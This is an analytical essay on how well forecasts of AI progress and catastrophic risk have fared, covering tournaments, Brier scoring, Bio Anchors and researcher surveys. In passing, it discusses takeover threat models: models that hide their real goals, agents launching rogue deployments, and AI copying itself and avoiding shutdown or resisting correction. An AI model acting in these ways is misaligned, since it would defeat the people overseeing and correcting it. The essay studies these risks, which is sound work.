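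OpenAI has allowed itself a similar exception. Since April 2025, its framework has let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception at the time. OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are stricter than simply allowing OpenAI to follow its competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

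The evidence about motives is weak. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made its promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but says this doesn't prove a connection. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints included the new policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei pointed to costly choices such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological content aggressively. A company can sincerely fear a technology and still build it because it trusts its rivals less. But outsiders can't tell that fear from a sales pitch, so they should look at the company's test results instead.

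### Is the danger always in the next model?

The most general complaint is that no result could prove those who warn of catastrophe wrong. According to this complaint, they said that GPT-2 was harmless but GPT-4 might not be, and when GPT-4 proved harmless too, they said the danger lay in superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company that helps to automate work with AI, and they say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

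Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that predicts something about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They point out that millions of people use AI every day, and it is rarely if ever found plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its real goals are. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

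Those who warn of catastrophe reply that their claim applies only to AI that is capable enough. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in March 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI, under anything like present conditions, was the death of everyone on Earth. Nobody has built such an AI, so the claim is untested. People who expect superintelligence to be safe also expect today's chatbots to behave well most of the time. If those who warn of catastrophe expect the same, the chatbots' good behavior can't show which side is right.

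How much a harmless model should reassure us therefore depends on what the critic expected of it. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a theory of AI danger, and the theory implies a 2% chance that each current model causes a catastrophe. Assume for simplicity that the models are certainly safe if the theory is false. After ten harmless models, confidence in the theory should fall to about 45%. If the theory had instead implied a 50% chance for a single model, one harmless release should lower confidence to 33%. A critic can point to the next model without moving the goalposts only if they said beforehand that this one was probably safe. Evan Hubinger did so in September 2026, when he called the risk from existing models low.

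Even so, people can use a conditional claim to avoid criticism. In *2023*, an essay about why he is "not a doomer", Dean Ball complains that many people in AI safety answer every doubt about what a superintelligence could do by repeating that it would be a superintelligence. Ball thinks machines will probably surpass human intelligence within ten years, but denies that intelligence can replace observation. If a dry planet were about to get rain, he argues, no mind could work out exactly where its rivers would run 50 years later. He adds that an AI trying to take over the world would also need money, physical resources and well-hidden knowledge. He is confident that it would fail, though he expects malicious people to do serious and perhaps catastrophic damage with AI.

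Those who warn of catastrophe could make their view easier to test by predicting what will happen before AI can overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that moment as a sharp line, because from then on a failure would be fatal and any method of control has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stretch in which AI can resist people in some situations but not others, and in which engineers can find and fix faults. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which made models much more obedient. METR thinks agents inside AI companies can already start small rogue deployments, so that stretch may have begun. The optimists' view will gain support if the methods that made chatbots obedient also stop agents from breaking into other companies' computers, while the case for alarm will be stronger if more capable agents keep finding ways around each fix.

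Some people on both sides have named evidence that would change their forecasts or policies, or have given reasons that imply it:

- Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't happen by then.
- Lifland and colleagues said in November that METR's report was the biggest single reason for their earlier dates. A serious error in METR's estimate should therefore move them later again.
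- Hubinger bases his estimate partly on Anthropic's lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, so a convincing plan should lower it.
- Ball would support banning AI development if he believed that an AI could go almost overnight from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery of it.

The first two concern when powerful AI will arrive, and risk critics have made that fairly easy to check. Whether it would be hostile is much harder to test, and Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case there. They say Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new observation afterwards and never make clear predictions in advance. The simplest answer would be to publish such predictions, with probabilities, about the next generation of agents before anyone trains it.

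## Whose forecasts have been right, and what does that say about the risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 people gave probabilities for many questions about threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The other 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

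By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
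| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

### How to grade a probability

The usual grade for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025, so the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84.

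Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance. If they say so, they can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and any other answer has a worse expected score. If the error weren't squared, their best answer would be 0%.

The experts gave the gold medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their Brier score is only about 12% better. The logarithmic score, −ln *p*, separates the groups more, at 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts (lower is better). On both scores, both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% would have.

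Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

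### Most forecasts of AI ability were too slow

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH once. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned for the test. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, found that forecasters in a cash-prize tournament on the site Metaculus had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

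Two risk critics, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the Olympiad to test their disagreement about how AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly smooth improvement, with plenty of visible steps before AI became extremely powerful, while Yudkowsky thought abrupt jumps more likely. In the winter of 2021–22 they recorded their forecasts for an AI gold medal by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached gold level in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only about two, so someone who had been evenly split between the two views should now be about two-thirds confident in his. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem, and the 2025 systems solved the other five problems but not that one.

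Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has run monthly surveys of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first surveys only 23% of experts expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. Models saturated FrontierMath in 2026, and in November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

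Later surveys went out of date even faster. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on that report noted that the jump was smaller than it looked, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three between them. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open.

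The institute also published a misleading headline about the panel's forecasts. It first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was closest to reality. The expected share can differ from the probability, just as a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The institute corrected its report after readers complained.

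Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

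Todd had also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, though Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

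Todd says one of his mistakes was forecasting a pace halfway between the one before 2024 and the faster one since. Extending a trend would have worked well, but only for someone who picked the right one. The right trend is easy to identify now, but it is much harder to know in advance whether a recent acceleration will last.

People who followed the field closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by AI Digest of 421 volunteers, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a test of hacking (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were furthest off on revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion,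 annualised, when the figure was $30.4 billion.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published the best-known long-range forecast in 2020. Her report, *Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI, using five comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the computing power that companies could afford would grow, and how fast better algorithms would let them get more ability from the same computing power. Her median date was in the 2050s.

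Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that much of Cotra's 2020 forecast has held up well. She assumed that progress would come mostly from computing power, which many people then doubted, and she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while later data put the increase at 200%, which means efficiency tripled each year. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at the later one, so by 2025 her estimate of the total gain was too low by a factor of about 65.

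Her main source for that number was a study of how much less computing power researchers needed each year to match a 2012 image-recognition program. The amount had halved about every 16 months, which meant efficiency grew roughly 68% a year. Cotra suspected this was too fast for more general AI and used a lower rate. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, so she should have used a higher rate. She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of her model.

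The forecast could still turn out to be right, since the 2050s are a long way off and progress could stall. But by 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. This counts against the view that people who warn about AI risk exaggerate how fast AI is coming, because for several years their most detailed forecast probably put its arrival decades too late.

### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders made most of the clear overestimates. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. The next month the company's head of information security, Jason Clinton, said that AI "employees" with their own memories and company logins would be working inside large firms within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026), published a year later, declared both predictions wrong. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024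 that AI was increasingly likely to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

Amodei also moved the goalposts, as this report defines the term, by changing his claim after the date had passed. *How I hope the EA community will respond*, an essay about a possible AI bubble, quotes him as saying that the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then saying, when pressed, that it held on many teams but not everywhere. He may have been right about those teams, but his original prediction had no such limit.

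The forecasts about jobs are less settled. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports that by mid-2026 Amodei was stressing how much more productive workers could become, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs. Their companies were both preparing to sell shares at the time, so it is hard to tell whether the two men had changed their minds or just their sales pitch. Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the industry had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications".

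Most forecasters were more accurate than Altman on this point. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Choosing the questions can choose the winner

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a public record of what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026, only one of the five settled predictions, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Company leaders had made three of the four that failed, which puts them near the bottom in this record, although Todd put them near the top.

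The two can be reconciled. Todd measures how far off a forecast was, so one that comes true a year late counts as a near miss, but it counts as a failure in the Ledger. Predictions also usually attract attention by being extreme, so a list of prominent ones will contain more failures than a list of typical ones. Todd's rule is also generous, since it allows company leaders up to three times as long as they predicted.

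| Predictions scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Four AI tests in the 2022 tournament | Experts did better than superforecasters, but both were too slow. |
| All 38 resolved questions in the tournament | The two groups did about equally well. |
| AI measures over 18 months (Todd) | Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters were much too slow. |
| Five settled "loud" predictions (AI Forecast Ledger) | Four failed, three of them by company leaders. |

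The results also depend on which questions are chosen. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review of 32 milestones whose dates 352 AI researchers had forecast in 2016, judged the researchers "just right" overall. *AI 2027* predicted moderately faster progress than has occurred, by its authors' own measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario's. Naam looks only at the length of real research tasks that agents can complete reliably, and finds that the scenario was more than 100 times too high. If that length doubled every four months, agents would close a hundredfold gap in a little over two years, but Naam's figures suggest that success on real work is growing more slowly.

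The mix of questions can determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose an enthusiast gives every predicted advance an 80% chance and a sceptic gives every one 20%. Eight out of ten predictions about benchmarks come true, but only two out of ten about jobs and daily life. On benchmarks, the enthusiast's average Brier score is 0.16 and the sceptic's is 0.52, where lower is better. On jobs and daily life the scores are reversed, so over all 20 questions they tie at 0.34.

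The fairest evidence therefore comes from asking everyone the same questions before anyone knows the answers, as the tournament and LEAP do. Forecasters in these studies have mostly underestimated AI's performance on tests, superforecasters often more than experts. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that progress will soon slow. It is much weaker evidence about how AI will affect society, where there are fewer good measures and forecasters have erred in both directions.

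### What surveys of extinction risk measure

More than half of the AI researchers who answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The survey was the fourth in a series that began in 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. On the main question, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. The median better describes a typical respondent because a minority with very high estimates pulls the average up.

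With a 10% response rate, the result depends on who chose to answer. Of the respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only about 34% of everyone invited. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply. Staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew on.

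The wording of the questions also affects the answers. The researchers' median estimate was 2042 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when AI could automate every occupation. It is hard to see how the two dates could really be 56 years apart, and the people who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. If wording can move a date by half a century, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction doesn't deserve much weight.

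In a Delphi study by researchers at MIT, 272 experts rated risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, losses of $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so a few very bad cyberattacks might qualify without threatening anyone's survival. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance and they were independent, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely. The risks are surely related, which lowers that figure. Still, these forecasts are much easier to check than one about 2100.

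*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers asked wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy, and someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1% could reasonably share it.

### Are accurate forecasters more worried?

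The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate participants had also been the most worried, or the least, their record would be a reason to trust them about extinction. Without such a link, neither side can currently cite the accuracy scores in its support. The result is fairly weak evidence that no link exists, because the two groups' accuracy barely differed and only some of the 38 questions concerned AI.

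Epoch AI found something similar in AI Digest's survey. Volunteers who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 no better than those who expected it later. Three-quarters of the volunteers gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines. They forecast benchmark scores well, but that doesn't show that their worry is correct.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger and had them look for the reason. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and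 avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since the two groups gave closer median chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years.

A forecast of a single catastrophe is also very hard to grade, and impossible if the catastrophe kills everyone. Even if the concerned group's 20% is right, there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe happens by 2100, and the sceptics would then have the better Brier score. That outcome would be weak evidence for the sceptics, since they gave it a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%. Someone who began evenly split between the two views would end up about 56% confident in the sceptics' view.

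Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on the hundreds of days given a 20% chance, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record. People have driven other species to extinction and lived through wars and plagues, but they have never shared the world with a machine more capable than themselves.

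For this reason the technology newsletter Big Technology calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" and says that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. The warning about precision is fair, since nobody has a method that can distinguish a 10% risk from a 15% risk. But people who decide whether to allow a new system, or which safeguards to require, have to act on some view of how likely disaster is. Rough numbers at least show when two people who both call the risk "serious" differ by a factor of 100.

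### Motive, defence and response

A forecast of catastrophe combines several claims, and only one of them is about ability. A simple version multiplies the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by the chance that it, or someone using it, pursues harmful ends, and then by the chance that human defences fail. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If we use that for the first factor and, as an illustration, 30% and 10% for the other two, the result is 2.4%. Becoming certain that such AI will arrive would raise the result only to 3%, while doubling the chance that defences fail would raise it to 4.8%.

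Better forecasts of ability can therefore only slightly raise the estimate for the century among people who already expect very capable AI by 2100, but they make a larger difference to estimates for the next few years. They can also affect the other factors, because the sooner such systems arrive, the less time people have to learn to control them and to repair weak computer networks. Sceptics whose low estimates rest on AI being many decades away should raise them a lot in light of the record, while those who rely on strong human defences have less reason to change.

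Test scores are weak evidence about a model's motives. Two people could predict the rise in FrontierMath scores perfectly and still disagree about whether a model that proves theorems will obey instructions. The July attack on Hugging Face is more relevant, but almost nobody had published a probability for an event of that kind. The closest questions in AI Digest's survey were about OpenAI's risk ratings. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons to High in 2025, which it did. This was one of the few scored forecasts about danger, and the forecasters again underestimated the pace. But OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution, so they had misjudged a company's decision as well as a model's ability.

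How people will respond is the hardest part to predict. David Krueger, who leads a nonprofit on large-scale AI risks, says in L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing AI more and more power as it automates the economy, including decisions about whom to kill in war. No benchmark measures how much power people will hand over. AI Digest's volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Forecasters who overestimate public concern may also overestimate how quickly governments will act, which would make their estimates of the risk too low. Those who wrongly expected AI to transform work quickly could be estimating the risk too high, if they also overestimate how fast AI can gain control of the economy.

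AI systems may eventually help with these questions, since they now forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. By July the best systems had probably matched that score, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the benchmark favours machines. In Metaculus's summer contest, professional forecasters still finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but the gap was so small that it could easily be chance, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

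Those contests mostly ask about elections, wars and markets over the next few months. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a verified treaty to slow AI, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was outside their reliable range, and admitted that this looked bad. He may be right, but a sceptic could dismiss an AI forecaster's high estimate of extinction risk in the same way.

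A forecast of catastrophe also depends on the answers to conditional questions, such as what a company would do if its model began to resist correction. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute is now preparing a test to measure how much AI forecasters have improved.
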